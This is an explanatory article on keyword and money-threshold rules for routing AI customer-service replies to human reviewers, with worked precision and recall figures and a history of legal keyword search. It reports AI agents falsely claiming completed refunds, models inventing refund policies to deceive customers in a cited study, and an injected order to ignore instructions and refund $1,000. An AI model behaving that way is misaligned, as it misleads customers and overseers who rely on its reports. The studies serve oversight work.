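# Keyword and money-threshold rules for deciding which AI replies a person checks

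## How a trigger rule works and how its errors are counted

Many companies let an AI model answer customers by chat or email and have people check some of its replies. A trigger rule is a fixed test that determines which replies or actions go to a reviewer. A keyword rule fires when a text contains a listed word, phrase or pattern, such as "refund" or "warranty". A money threshold fires when a sum exceeds a fixed limit. Both are easy to write and explain, but they send some harmless replies to a reviewer and let some faulty ones through.

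Suppose a customer asks a retailer for a refund and the AI drafts the answer "your refund of $245 has been processed". Before the draft goes out, the retailer's software compares it with a list of words, finds "refund" on the list and holds the draft for a reviewer. The reviewer looks up the order, finds no refund there, and either issues it or rewrites the sentence before the customer gets an answer. Without that word on the list, the customer would have received the draft within seconds and then waited for money that nobody had sent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the quoted sentence as an example of "false success", where an AI agent reports a finished task but the database shows that nothing happened.

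A reviewer needs more than the sentence to make that decision. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that each review request describe the action, explain the agent's reasoning, assess the impact and list what the agent has done so far. If nobody responds in time, the software should send the request to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default. It should also log who decided, when and why.

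A firm could send every draft to a person for review. Zendesk's *About auto assist* describes a product that does this. The AI suggests a reply, and a human agent approves or edits it before the customer sees anything. Only some actions, such as looking up an order's status, run unattended, and only if an administrator has approved them in advance. The drawback is that a person still handles every ticket.

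Checking every reply is hard at high volume. Alibaba's marketplace Taobao handles up to a million service chats a day during big promotions, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba assigned a human supervisor to each chat its AI handled, but the supervisors could not watch everything, so the company added algorithms to flag the chats most likely to fail. Manual review often covers less than 1% of a contact center's volume, according to Google Cloud's *Overview* of its quality-checking product, though Google sells the automated alternative. Firms also have a legal reason to check replies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells firms that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It wants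 someone with appropriate experience to review refund exchanges regularly but does not ask for a check of every one, so the firm has to choose which to check.

### What a rule can test, and when

A rule can test the customer's message, the AI's reply, or the action the AI is about to take. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has examples of all three. In one, length limits, blocklists and pattern filters check a message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 before any refund function can run. Other filters check the AI's output for things like personal data. For actions, the guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change records, whether those changes are reversible and how much money is at stake. Large refunds go to a person until the firm has more confidence in the agent.

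The choice matters because each text holds different evidence. A rule on the customer's message fires before the AI replies, so it cannot separate good answers from bad ones. A rule on the action checks a specific sum and account, which are less ambiguous than prose. But it would have missed the $245 reply, because the AI issued no refund for the rule to stop.

A firm also chooses whether a person checks a reply before or after it is sent. Checking before can prevent harm but makes the customer wait. Checking afterwards avoids the delay, but by then the customer has read the reply and may have acted on it. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells a tool for reviewing conversations after its AI agent, Fin, has replied. Perrott explains in *How to create a Monitor* that a conversation joins the review queue once Fin has finished with it or someone has closed it. The firm can draw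 a random sample or a targeted set, and Tyrangiel's *Monitors explained* lists legal threats and policy breaches among the possible targets. A conversation qualifies only if Fin and the customer have each sent at least two messages, so the queue never includes a customer who asks one question, believes a wrong answer and leaves.

Review is also different from a hand-off, in which a person takes over the whole conversation from the AI. Firms often use the same words to trigger either. HubSpot's *Set up and customize the customer agent's handoff process* gives a sample instruction that sends the conversation to a human representative at once if the customer's message contains "Cancellation" or "Refund". A recipe for developers from Nylas, which makes tools that connect software to email, uses both review and hand-off. A person takes over on refunds, account changes and legal threats, and the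 AI must not draft any reply. The AI drafts replies on other matters, but each draft waits for approval.

Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat in which a customer had paid 653 and been refunded 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue with it. The customer kept asking, and a human worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and paid back the rest. The wrong reply had already reached the customer, and the correction came three messages later. How well such corrections work seems to depend on when they start. When Alibaba's algorithm handed chats to people because the problem was beyond the AI, customers' ratings matched those of similar chats that people had handled throughout. When it handed them over because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale.

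Hand-offs and reviews also need separate scoring. A hand-off can be right even if the AI has made no mistake, for example because the customer wants to talk to a person, whereas reviewing a sound reply only uses up the reviewer's time. The counts below are for reviews.

### The subject of a reply and the fault in it

A reply needs checking if a competent, attentive reviewer would have changed or stopped it. A false promise that a tired reviewer approves still counts as a fault, because the approval doesn't make it harmless.

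A keyword detects the subject of a reply, but the firm wants to detect faults. "Refunds take five working days" is about money and, if true, needs no action. Another of Advani's examples, "your return request has been submitted", is false when no return exists, but it contains neither "refund" nor "warranty", so a rule that looks for those words misses it.

Keywords work well for finding text about a particular subject. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a keyword method and a language-model method to find paragraphs about wages or labour in records of talks with firms, and rated both highly accurate against the consensus of human readers. It praises keyword matching as completely transparent but warns that the method ignores meaning and may produce many false positives.

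Advani first used the database to identify 1,730 failures among 9,876 simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations. Advani then ran word patterns over their closing messages to separate false claims from honest admissions, looking for wording such as "successfully" or a refund with a sum attached. The patterns agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a checked sample. They worked because the database had already identified the failures. Applied to all the conversations, they would also have matched true reports of refunds.

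False successes are worded somewhat differently from real ones. Models that Advani trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those models needed thousands of weighted terms and labelled examples, and their score fell below 0.70 when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. General-purpose AI judges that read the conversations to decide whether the task was complete never scored above 0.65, and they tended to take confident language as proof. A rule that only checks for subject words uses less information than any of these methods.

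### Four cells and four rates

Each reply screened by a trigger rule falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the rule flagged it and whether it needed checking. The table shows the number of replies in each cell for a hypothetical set of 10,000, of which 100 needed checking.

| | Needed checking | Did not need checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,080 |
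| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four rates come out of it:

- Precision is the share of flagged replies that needed checking: 90 of 1,080, or about 8%.
- Recall is the share of replies needing checking that the rule flagged: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that the rule flagged: 990 of 9,900, or 10%.
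- The base rate is the share of all replies that need checking: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

A rule that over-flags sends many sound replies to review, so its precision is low. Under-flagging lets faulty replies through, which lowers recall. Some writers report the miss rate instead of recall, which is one minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that monitor other AI models for misbehavior, reports the miss rate alongside the false alarm rate and warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people downstream.

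The labels vary because not everyone counts the same event as "positive". Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, study when to trust an AI's decision on harmful online content and when to pass it to a person. They define a true positive as a correct AI decision that the system trusted, so their false positive is a missed fault, the bottom left cell above. They also assign a cost to each cell. A missed fault incurs the cost of the error, a needless flag costs one review, and a caught fault costs one review but avoids the cost of the error.

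The four rates are tied together:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all replies that are both faulty and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged, giving the share of all replies that enter the queue. With the figures from the table, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the harmless share is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the denominator is 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108. Dividing 0.009 by 0.108 gives 0.083, so about 8% of flagged replies are faulty.

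### Why a good rule flags mostly harmless replies

If 100 of 10,000 replies are faulty, a rule that flags 90% of the faulty replies and 10% of the harmless ones would have reviewers open 1,080 drafts to find 90 faults. That is about twelve drafts per fault, because there are far more harmless replies than faulty ones. Even if the rule caught all 100 faults, precision would rise only to about 9%. To make half of the flags worthwhile, the firm would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%. For a keyword rule, that rate is the share of harmless replies that contain a listed word. If "refund" is listed and customers write in about refunds all day, the rate will be high however carefully someone chose the list.

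Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of AI monitors, treats 8% as a realistic base rate for malicious requests and calculates that only 44% of flagged requests would then be malicious. The imaginary rule above would also have a precision of 44% at that base rate, but 90% on a test set where half the replies were faulty. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common faults were in the data behind it.

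Advani's measurements can be used to check the formula. False successes made up 616 of the 8,762 conversations that ended in either a false success or a real one, a base rate of 7%. Advani ranked conversations by a trained detector's suspicion score and flagged the highest-ranked ones for human review. The formula's denominator is the share of conversations flagged, so precision should equal recall times 7%, divided by that share.

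| Share flagged | Recall | Precision by the formula | Precision Advani reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 51% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 31% |

The rows also show that raising the share of replies flagged from 5% to 20% catches most of the remaining faults, but more than two in three flags are then needless. Precision depends just as much on the 7% fault rate, which comes from simulated tasks that agents often failed. If only 1% of replies were faulty, the same detector at the middle row's setting would have a precision of about 12% instead of 50%.

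Overall accuracy hides the difference between the two kinds of error. The imaginary rule classifies 9,000 of its 10,000 replies correctly, or 90%, while a rule that never flags anything classifies 9,900 correctly. Perrott describes a test screen where Intercom's customers mark whether each sample conversation was correctly flagged or passed. The screen then shows an overall pass rate and lists the mismatches. The list is more useful than the rate because it separates the two kinds of error.

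Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. The log of the review queue shows what share of flagged replies the reviewers changed, which is the precision if the reviewers were paying attention. (The share of flagged faults that they notice and stop is the reviewer catch rate.) Measuring recall requires an estimate of how many faults the rule missed, and nobody has read the unflagged replies. A firm has to have people read a random sample of them, and the sample must be large when faults are rare. In the imaginary case, 10 faults lie among 8,920 unflagged replies, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one fault, and a sample of 100 would contain none nine times in ten.

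## A keyword rule for refund and warranty replies, worked through with numbers

Software vendors publish sample keyword lists, and most of the entries are words customers use every day. BIK's *Escalation Rules*, a help page for an AI support agent, gives four examples of messages that should send a conversation to a person: "I need more help", "This didn't solve my problem", "I want a refund" and "Cancel my order". The AI stops replying as soon as any rule matches. Kommunicate, which sells chatbots, gives a much longer list in a guide it updated in June 2026. It includes "overcharged" and "double billed" for billing, "lawsuit", "attorney" and "suing" for legal trouble, and "cancel subscription" for customers who are about to leave. The crisis words include "urgent" and "dying", so a garden centre that used the list would send a person every message about a dying plant.

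Typewise, another vendor, includes "legal", "chargeback", "breach" and "refund now" among its examples. Some rules use only one keyword. In *Trigger / Filter Question*, a 2022 thread on Zendesk's user forum, a contributor suggests tagging web-form tickets that contain "refund" if the customer has not used the refund form.

These lists apply to the customer's message, and a match usually leads to a hand-off. A shop that wants to review its AI's replies needs a list for those too. Zendesk's *Creating exact text match AI insight spotlights* describes a filter that can search the agent's messages, the customer's, or both, and marks closed conversations for review. AWS's *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website* describes keyword rules that a firm can restrict to conversations handled by a particular AI agent. The rule can then create a task for a reviewer, but not while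 a chat is in progress.

None of the vendors' examples includes "warranty" or "guarantee", although a wrong statement about a warranty can cost a shop more than one about a refund.

### An invented shop

The shop in this section and all its counts are invented. It sells kitchen equipment online, and its AI writes 10,000 replies a day, of which 200 need checking. The shop holds back any reply that contains "refund", "warranty" or "guarantee", singular or plural, until a reviewer has looked at it.

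The rule flags 1,800 replies a day, and 120 of them are faulty, so its precision is 6.7% and its recall 60%. The other 1,680 are harmless, which makes the false alarm rate 17%. If each check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 90 hours a day, or twelve people working seven and a half hours each. Each person finds one fault every 45 minutes on average, assuming they notice every fault they see.

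The rule is still better than checking replies at random. Reviewers would find about 36 faults in 1,800 random replies, but they find more than three times as many when they use the three keywords, because this shop's AI makes more mistakes about money and warranties than about other things.

Suppose the shop has only eight reviewers, who can work a total of 60 hours a day. That leaves 30 hours of drafts unchecked, and what happens to those drafts depends on a setting that few people would think of as part of the rule. Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* describes an option for Intercom's AI agent to hold a draft and ask a person for input. The firm can make the draft wait indefinitely or have the agent send the original draft after a set time. With a time limit, a third of the invented shop's flagged drafts would go out unread. If the faults are spread evenly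 through the queue, the reviewers would catch 80 instead of 120, and recall would be 40%.

Precision this low is common in finance, where firms have long used word lists to search staff messages for misconduct. A-Team Insight's *AI and the Operational Reality of e-Comms Surveillance* reports interviews with executives at 16 financial firms, whose "false positive rates" exceeded 90% and in some cases reached 99%. A-Team Insight elsewhere describes this figure as a share of alerts, so it implies precision below 10% and doesn't measure the false alarm rate. One large institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them, so its false alarm rate would have been only about 0.1% even if every alert had been false.

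The interviewees said that reviewers and managers spent 40% to 60% of their time clearing false alarms. When interviewees were asked what they would change with a magic wand, the most radical answer was to "delete all lexicons". Saifr, a vendor in this market, commissioned the survey and had an interest in hearing criticism of word lists. The interviews also cover too few firms to give an industry average.

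### Widening and narrowing the list

The manager of the invented shop worries about the 80 faults that go out each day and adds "money back", "covered", "replace" and "credit" to the keyword list. The wider list flags 3,200 replies and catches 160 faults. The reviewers then complain about the workload, so the manager cuts the list to phrases that promise a refund, such as "we'll refund" and "your refund is on its way". That list flags 500 replies and catches 70 faults.

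| List | Flagged | Faults caught | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (refund promises) | 500 | 70 | 14% | 35% | 4% | 25 |
| Original (three words) | 1,800 | 120 | 6.7% | 60% | 17% | 90 |
| Wide (seven words and phrases) | 3,200 | 160 | 5% | 80% | 31% | 160 |

Precision drops only from 6.7% to 5% because the figure averages the new flags with the old ones. Of the 1,400 flags the wide list adds, only 40 are useful, or one in 35. Reviewing the added flags takes 70 more hours a day, or an hour and three quarters for each extra fault. Finding the last 40 faults would take even longer, an average of eight and a half hours each, because someone would have to read all 6,800 unflagged replies.

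The shop can use these figures to decide how long the list should be if it knows roughly what a fault costs. At $25 an hour, each additional fault caught costs about $33 when the shop moves from the narrow list to the original one, and about $44 when it moves from the original to the wide one. If the average fault costs the shop $40, the original list is worth the extra hours but the wide list is not. This calculation treats all faults as equally expensive, which is a poor assumption for a shop that handles both refunds and warranties.

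The narrow list has the best precision, but it covers only faults in which the AI gives too much away. An AI can also refuse a refund that the shop owes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models for this. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to make sure it knew what the customer was entitled to, such as a refund to the original card. They then gave the same model a private business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer.

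On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* covered eight kinds of service, and in most of them the models usually lied by inventing a policy. A shop that doesn't push its AI to save money should see fewer such lies. But the original list would send a reply like "We can't refund opened packages to a card" to the queue, while the narrow list would let it through.

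### Why no list cures both errors

Adding a word to a list can only add flags, so recall may rise but the number of false alarms can't fall. Removing a word, or adding a condition that a reply must also meet, has the opposite effect. A shop can sometimes raise recall and reduce false alarms together by replacing a bad word with better ones, such as "credit" with "store credit" and "credited". After a few such replacements, each further change reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

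The gains run out because most words are only slightly more common in faulty replies than in harmless ones. In the invented shop, 60% of faulty replies and 17% of harmless ones contain one of the three original words, a ratio of about 3.5. The wide list flags another 20% of faulty replies and 14% of harmless ones, a ratio of only 1.4. Since the shop has 49 harmless replies for every faulty one, a word would have to be 49 times as common in faulty replies for half of its flags to be worthwhile. Even the promises on the narrow list are only about 8 times as common in faulty replies.

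A keyword rule also cannot separate true replies from false ones that use the same words. Suppose that 100 of the replies on the narrow list consist of the sentence "We've sent your refund", and that it is false for 14 of the customers. Any rule that checks only the text of the reply must flag all 100 or none of them, because the difference between the 14 and the other 86 is in the payment records.

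### Sound replies that match

The most common false alarms in a shop like this are probably correct statements of policy, such as "You can ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery." Others are replies that use the listed word to explain that no refund is due, such as "We never charged your card, so there's no refund to wait for."

Sometimes the AI only repeats the customer's word: "You asked about a refund for order 5512. Could you send me a photo of the crack?" People who build hate speech filters have the same problem, because a reply often has to mention what it answers. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for such filters, includes cases of negation, and several of the campaigners and other specialists interviewed for it worried about filters that misclassify answers to hateful posts.

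Link titles and standard footers can cause more false matches than any of these, because the same text appears in thousands of replies. "Your parcel arrives on Friday. See also: Delivery, Returns and Refund Policy" matches the list although the answer is about a parcel. If the shop put "30-day money-back guarantee" under every message, the rule would flag all 10,000 replies.

The wide list adds words with several meanings, such as "credit" and "replace", so it can match replies that don't offer store credit or a new blender. Two examples are "Please enter your credit card number again" and "I'll replace the old address with the new one."

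### Faulty replies that don't match

The replies below are all wrong, and the original list would miss every one of them. So would the wide list.

| Cause | Sample reply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "We'll put the $60 back on your card by Friday." | Nobody has ordered the payment. |
| Another form of the word | "I've refunded your order." | The order shows no refund. |
| Misspelling | "Your waranty runs until 2031." | It ends in 2028. |
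| Another language | "Ya le hemos devuelto los 60 euros." (Spanish: "We have already returned the 60 euros to you.") | The shop has returned nothing. |
| False coverage period, no listed word | "If the motor fails within five years, we'll send you a new one." | The shop's promise lasts two years. |
| Another subject | "This pan is safe in the oven at 250°C." | The handle melts at 180°C. |

AI models rarely misspell words, so the misspelling row matters more for rules that check what customers type. Paraphrase is a bigger problem for rules that check replies, because an AI has no fixed script and the shop can't list every way of saying that money is coming. No list of refund and warranty terms, however complete, can catch the replies in the last row.

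Studies that use word lists on other kinds of text report similar gaps. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) searched for security rules in the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A list of typical rule words found about two-thirds of them. The 32 it missed were written as statements instead of commands, ran across headings or fragments, or used words that were not on the list. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a pattern-based tool looking for vague terms in privacy policies missed "transaction history" and "survey data", which language models found.

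*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has examples closer to the invented shop, set at a simulated online retailer's support desk. In one task, the operator tells the AI never to say that the company has denied a refund and to say instead that the request is with Finance. The policy doesn't allow the refund, and nobody has sent Finance anything, so "Your request is with Finance" is a false statement about a refund. It contains no word from either list. In another task, a user asks the AI to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the AI's tools can issue one. The original list would miss a false "We've added a $20 credit to your account", but the wide list would flag it.

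### Why warranties need a rule of their own

The invented shop uses one keyword list for refund and warranty replies, but the two kinds have little in common. A refund reply often names a sum, concerns one order and leads to a payment. A reviewer can check it against the order record in a minute or two. If the reply is false, the customer will probably notice the missing money within a couple of weeks and complain. The shop then learns about at least some of the faults its rule missed.

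A statement about a warranty may contain no sum, lead to no action and never use the word "warranty". Under New York's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use words such as "warrant" or "guarantee", or intend to give a warranty. Mere opinion or praise doesn't count, so "this is a wonderful blender" should be harmless, but "this blender crushes ice" could be a warranty if it helped persuade the customer to buy. A court would still have to decide whether a chat message was part of the bargain, which seems easier to argue for a message sent before the sale than for one sent a year later.

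Suppose a shop sells a $120 blender with a two-year warranty, and the AI tells buyers the warranty lasts five years. If one blender in ten fails during the extra three years, and the shop has to honor the promise, each such reply costs it $12 on average, which is less than most refunds. But the AI may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and a thousand buyers would bring the cost to $12,000. The first complaints might not come for more than two years. No money limit would stop the reply, because the reply contains no sum to compare with the limit.

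A list for warranties would therefore have to include product claims such as "years", "lifetime", "waterproof" and "if it breaks". Those words occur in a large share of ordinary answers to people deciding what to buy, so the false alarm rate would be high. But the shop may need to catch a repeated mistake only once, because a reviewer who finds a wrong coverage period can correct the product information behind it and prevent the same error in later replies. Catching a false refund promise usually helps one customer. A shop could reasonably accept low recall for warranty replies if it acts on each fault it finds, but not for refund replies.

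### What the usual repairs fix and break

Word stems catch different forms of the same word. In AWS's *Use a Word or phrase condition in a Contact Lens rule*, an exact match covers the singular and plural, and an asterisk after the first letters covers every word that starts with them. "Refund*" would catch "refunded", which the invented shop's list misses, but it would also flag every mention of a "refundable deposit". The problem is worse with stems of common words. "Cover*" finds "coverage" and "covers", but in a kitchen shop it also finds every mention of a pan cover.

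A pattern can require a number next to a word. For example, "[number] years" would match "we'll fix it free for 5 years", which contains no listed word, but it would also match "suitable for children over 3 years". AWS recognizes only digits in that position, so the pattern would miss "five years". Zendesk's ticket rules don't recognize special characters, according to its *How does the comment text condition work?*, so a firm presumably can't search there for a dollar sign.

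Exclusions remove known false alarms. Google Cloud's *Analyze conversations using Custom Highlights* describes a feature that lets a firm enter one set of keywords to match and another to exclude. The shop in this example might exclude "refund policy". But if the exclusion cancels the whole match, the reply "Under our refund policy, I've sent you $80" would also go out unchecked, even if nobody had sent the money.

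Deleting standard text before the rule runs is safer because the rule still searches the rest of the reply. Microsoft's *Best practices for managing the volume of alerts in communication compliance* recommends filtering out email signatures and disclaimers if they cause many useless alerts. NICE CXone's *Configure Ignored Phrases* describes a similar list, on which each phrase must have at least two words.

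Suppose that 600 of the invented shop's 1,800 flags come only from link titles. Ignoring the titles would save 30 hours of review a day. About 1% of those 600 replies are faulty, the same rate as in replies outside the list, so the reviewers would miss about six faults that they had been finding by chance. The rule would then flag 1,200 replies and catch 114 faults, with a precision of 9.5% and a recall of 57%. The time saved is worth the missed faults, and the shop should make this change before any other. But the change doesn't help with the paraphrases or the false coverage periods, and it can do harm if the ignored phrase is itself a promise. If the shop ignores "money-back guarantee" because it is in the footer, the rule won't flag a reply in which the AI offers one on a clearance item.

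Negation is hard to filter correctly. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) categorized the errors that several programs made on medical notes. In "no further investigation of weight loss", the "no" applies to the investigation, and the patient has lost weight. In "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", it applies to the pain but not to the abrasion. A shop's AI writes similar sentences, such as "No need to send the mug back, I've issued your refund", which contains "no" and "refund" and promises money. Even a filter that caught only true negations would let wrong refusals go out unchecked, as the narrow list already does.

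A rule can separate two meanings of a word by checking the words near it. AWS gives the example of matching "credit" only where "card" is not within one word of it. For the invented shop, this would keep most requests for credit card numbers out of the queue, but it would also miss "I'll credit card ending 4417 with $60", which is a promise to pay. Similarly, matching "refund" only near "sent" or "issued" would keep out most policy quotations but also miss "your refund will reach you on Monday".

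A team has to repeat all of this work for each language. NICE CXone keeps its ignored phrases separately by language, and AWS supports pattern matching only in some languages. What counts as a whole word also varies by language. Zendesk notes that its rules don't use spaces as word boundaries for Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, except around numerals.

Some vendors let firms set rules by topic instead of by keyword. Open.cx's *Handoff Topics* tells firms to describe subjects such as "refund requests" in plain language, with "No keywords or regex" (a regex is a formal search pattern), and an AI model decides whether a conversation fits. Gorgias' *Customize how AI Agent hands over to your team* also uses plain-language topics, though it keeps a separate rule for particular words. A model can recognize "put it back on your card" as a refund, probably in Spanish too, so it should miss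 fewer refund replies than a word list.

But a model that recognizes refunds perfectly would still flag every correct answer about them, because it detects the topic of a reply and not whether the reply is wrong. Open.cx warns that too broad a list leaves the AI with nothing to do, and Perrott says that broader instructions lead to more hand-offs and fewer problems solved by the AI. Gorgias's AI also reviews its own draft before replying and hands over if it judges the draft not accurate enough to send, which is closer to what the invented shop needs.

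Firms that keep a word list tend to fix only its false alarms, because reviewers don't see what the list misses. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*, a vendor's summary of a case brought by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes a firm that added and removed keywords over the years purely to reduce false alarms. The firm did not regularly test how well the list worked or use the changes to look for new kinds of risk.

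## Keyword search in lawsuits: how much it missed, and how the misses were found

Lawyers searched large text collections by keyword decades before firms used word lists to screen AI replies. Each side in a big lawsuit must find the relevant documents among thousands of others, and a side that misses one can lose the case. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much such searches missed. They studied STAIRS, IBM's search program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had gathered to defend itself in court. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as a $237 million suit over the building of the San Francisco area's rapid transit system.

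### How the lawyers searched

The two lawyers who led the defense wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned each request into a query, usually a combination of words that had to appear together. They sent copies of the results to the lawyer, who rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant and could ask for another search. Every request went through several revisions. The search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they had enough, meaning more than 75% of the relevant documents.

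The researchers scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79.0% of the documents a search retrieved were relevant, but it found only 20.0% of the relevant documents. Only one of the 40 searches passed the lawyers' 75% mark, and the worst found 2.8% of the relevant documents.

The searches did better on the documents that mattered most. The lawyers wanted every vital document, and *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the searches found 48% of them on average, give or take 15 points. That average leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that everybody missed, the average would fall to 33%.

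Using paralegals as go-betweens doesn't seem to explain the result. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents, compared with 11% for the paralegals. Five searches are too few to tell that difference from chance.

### How the researchers found the missing documents

To estimate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed, and these were rare in the collection. Blair estimates that most requests had 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000. If a request had 150 and the search found 30, a random sample of 400 of the remaining documents would contain about one of the 120 it missed. The researchers tried sampling the whole collection at random and found no missed documents.

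They therefore sampled from groups of documents that were likely to contain misses. If a query required four words, they looked at documents that contained only three of them, then only two, and so on. They also added synonyms. They gave random samples from these groups to the lawyers, who didn't know that the documents came from outside their own search results. They then used the share that the lawyers rated relevant to estimate the number of misses in each group.

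This method counts no misses outside the chosen groups, so 20% is a ceiling. The true recall was probably lower.

### Words that nobody predicted

One request concerned an accident, and the query combined the word "accident" with several names. The researchers later found relevant documents that called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. People who criticized what had happened tended to write "accident", while people who might have been to blame preferred something like "unfortunate situation". One letter referred to it only as "the subject of your last letter".

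Another request used the phrase "trap correction". Other documents called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method". It was also tested in another city, and everyone who wrote about those tests called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time.

A third request was about the quantity of steel. Some of the documents that the search missed gave the number of girders, beams or frames instead of a quantity of steel.

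An engineer had spent 18 months building a thesaurus for the program, at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair, it didn't turn up a single relevant document that ordinary searching had missed. The thesaurus linked engineering terms to each other, but the lawyers needed the different ways people had written about the legal issues. A shop that buys a ready-made list of refund synonyms could have the same problem, because whoever wrote the list has not read the shop's replies.

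The lawyers thought they had found most of what they needed because they saw only what the searches had retrieved, and four in five of those documents were useful. Blair borrows the term "fallacy of abundance" for the way finding plenty of material on a subject makes people think that little remains hidden. The lawyers sometimes asked for more searching even when nearly everything they had received was relevant, so they don't seem to have simply mistaken precision for recall. But they couldn't have learned from their screens or printouts that recall was 20%.

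### Salton's objection and Blair's replies

Blair and Maron had argued that full-text search works badly on large collections and that indexing by hand is better when a user needs high recall. The computer scientist Gerard Salton, who had published some of the early favorable tests of automatic text search, used their averages but rejected their conclusions in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He pointed out that they had not compared STAIRS with a hand-made index or with a smaller collection.

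Salton also argued that 20% recall with 75% to 80% precision was normal, and even good, for a search that aims at precision. The evidence came from Medlars, a medical literature service whose staff indexed more than 700,000 documents by hand. Its narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Its broad searches had 89% recall and 20% precision, and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents instead of 40 or 50. In a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant items, while a hand-made index found 56%. Salton concluded that the size of a collection matters less than its subject and the type of question.

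Blair's 1986 article disputes the recall figures from older tests, including those of Medlars. The testers had asked searchers in advance which documents should turn up, or had relied on experts to say what was missing, and Blair argued that both methods overlook many misses. If he was right, Salton was comparing a strict estimate for STAIRS with lenient ones for its rivals. Blair and Maron's *Full-text information retrieval* (1990) answered Salton's article point by point. In 1996 Blair added that the conditions had favored STAIRS. The lawyers and paralegals had picked every document in the collection themselves over the course of a year, and IBM used the same people to demonstrate the program to potential customers. Blair also acknowledged that the study had not compared STAIRS with hand-made indexes.

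Salton was right that the study could not show indexing by hand to be better. But a firm choosing a trigger rule has no index to use instead, and the two sides disagree about very little that matters to that choice. Neither side claimed that the lawyers' searches had found most of the relevant documents. The Medlars figures show that users can get much higher recall if they are willing to read ten times as much. The lawyers might well have read that much, but they had no reason to broaden a search that they believed had already found 75% of the relevant documents.

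### What carries over to AI replies

The lawyers were looking for documents about a subject. A memo about the accident was relevant whether or not it was accurate, so most documents with the right combination of words were useful. A firm that reviews AI replies is looking for faults, and most replies about refunds are correct. The firm therefore can't use the lawyers' 79% precision to predict the precision of its own rule. In the invented shop, the three-word rule has a precision of 6.7%.

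A word list will miss some replies about refunds for the same reason that the lawyers' queries missed documents about the accident, but probably not four out of five. One AI model writes all of a shop's replies, and its wording varies less than that of the lawsuit's documents, which hundreds of people with different motives wrote over several years. The lawyers' queries also usually required several words at once, and each added word excludes some relevant documents. In one of Blair and Maron's examples, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60%. The chance of finding a given relevant document with both words is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. A trigger rule avoids this loss because it normally needs only one of its words to match.

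Other differences make the shop's task harder. The average document in the lawsuit's database had about 10,000 characters, so a writer who avoided a word in one paragraph might still use it in the next. A chat reply may have only two sentences. The lawyers also read each search's results and revised the query, whereas a trigger rule can run unchanged for months.

The lawsuit's figures also can't show how common faults are on other subjects, so a firm has to measure its own recall. For example, no list of refund and warranty words would catch a wrong oven temperature.

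### Generative AI against machine learning in 2026

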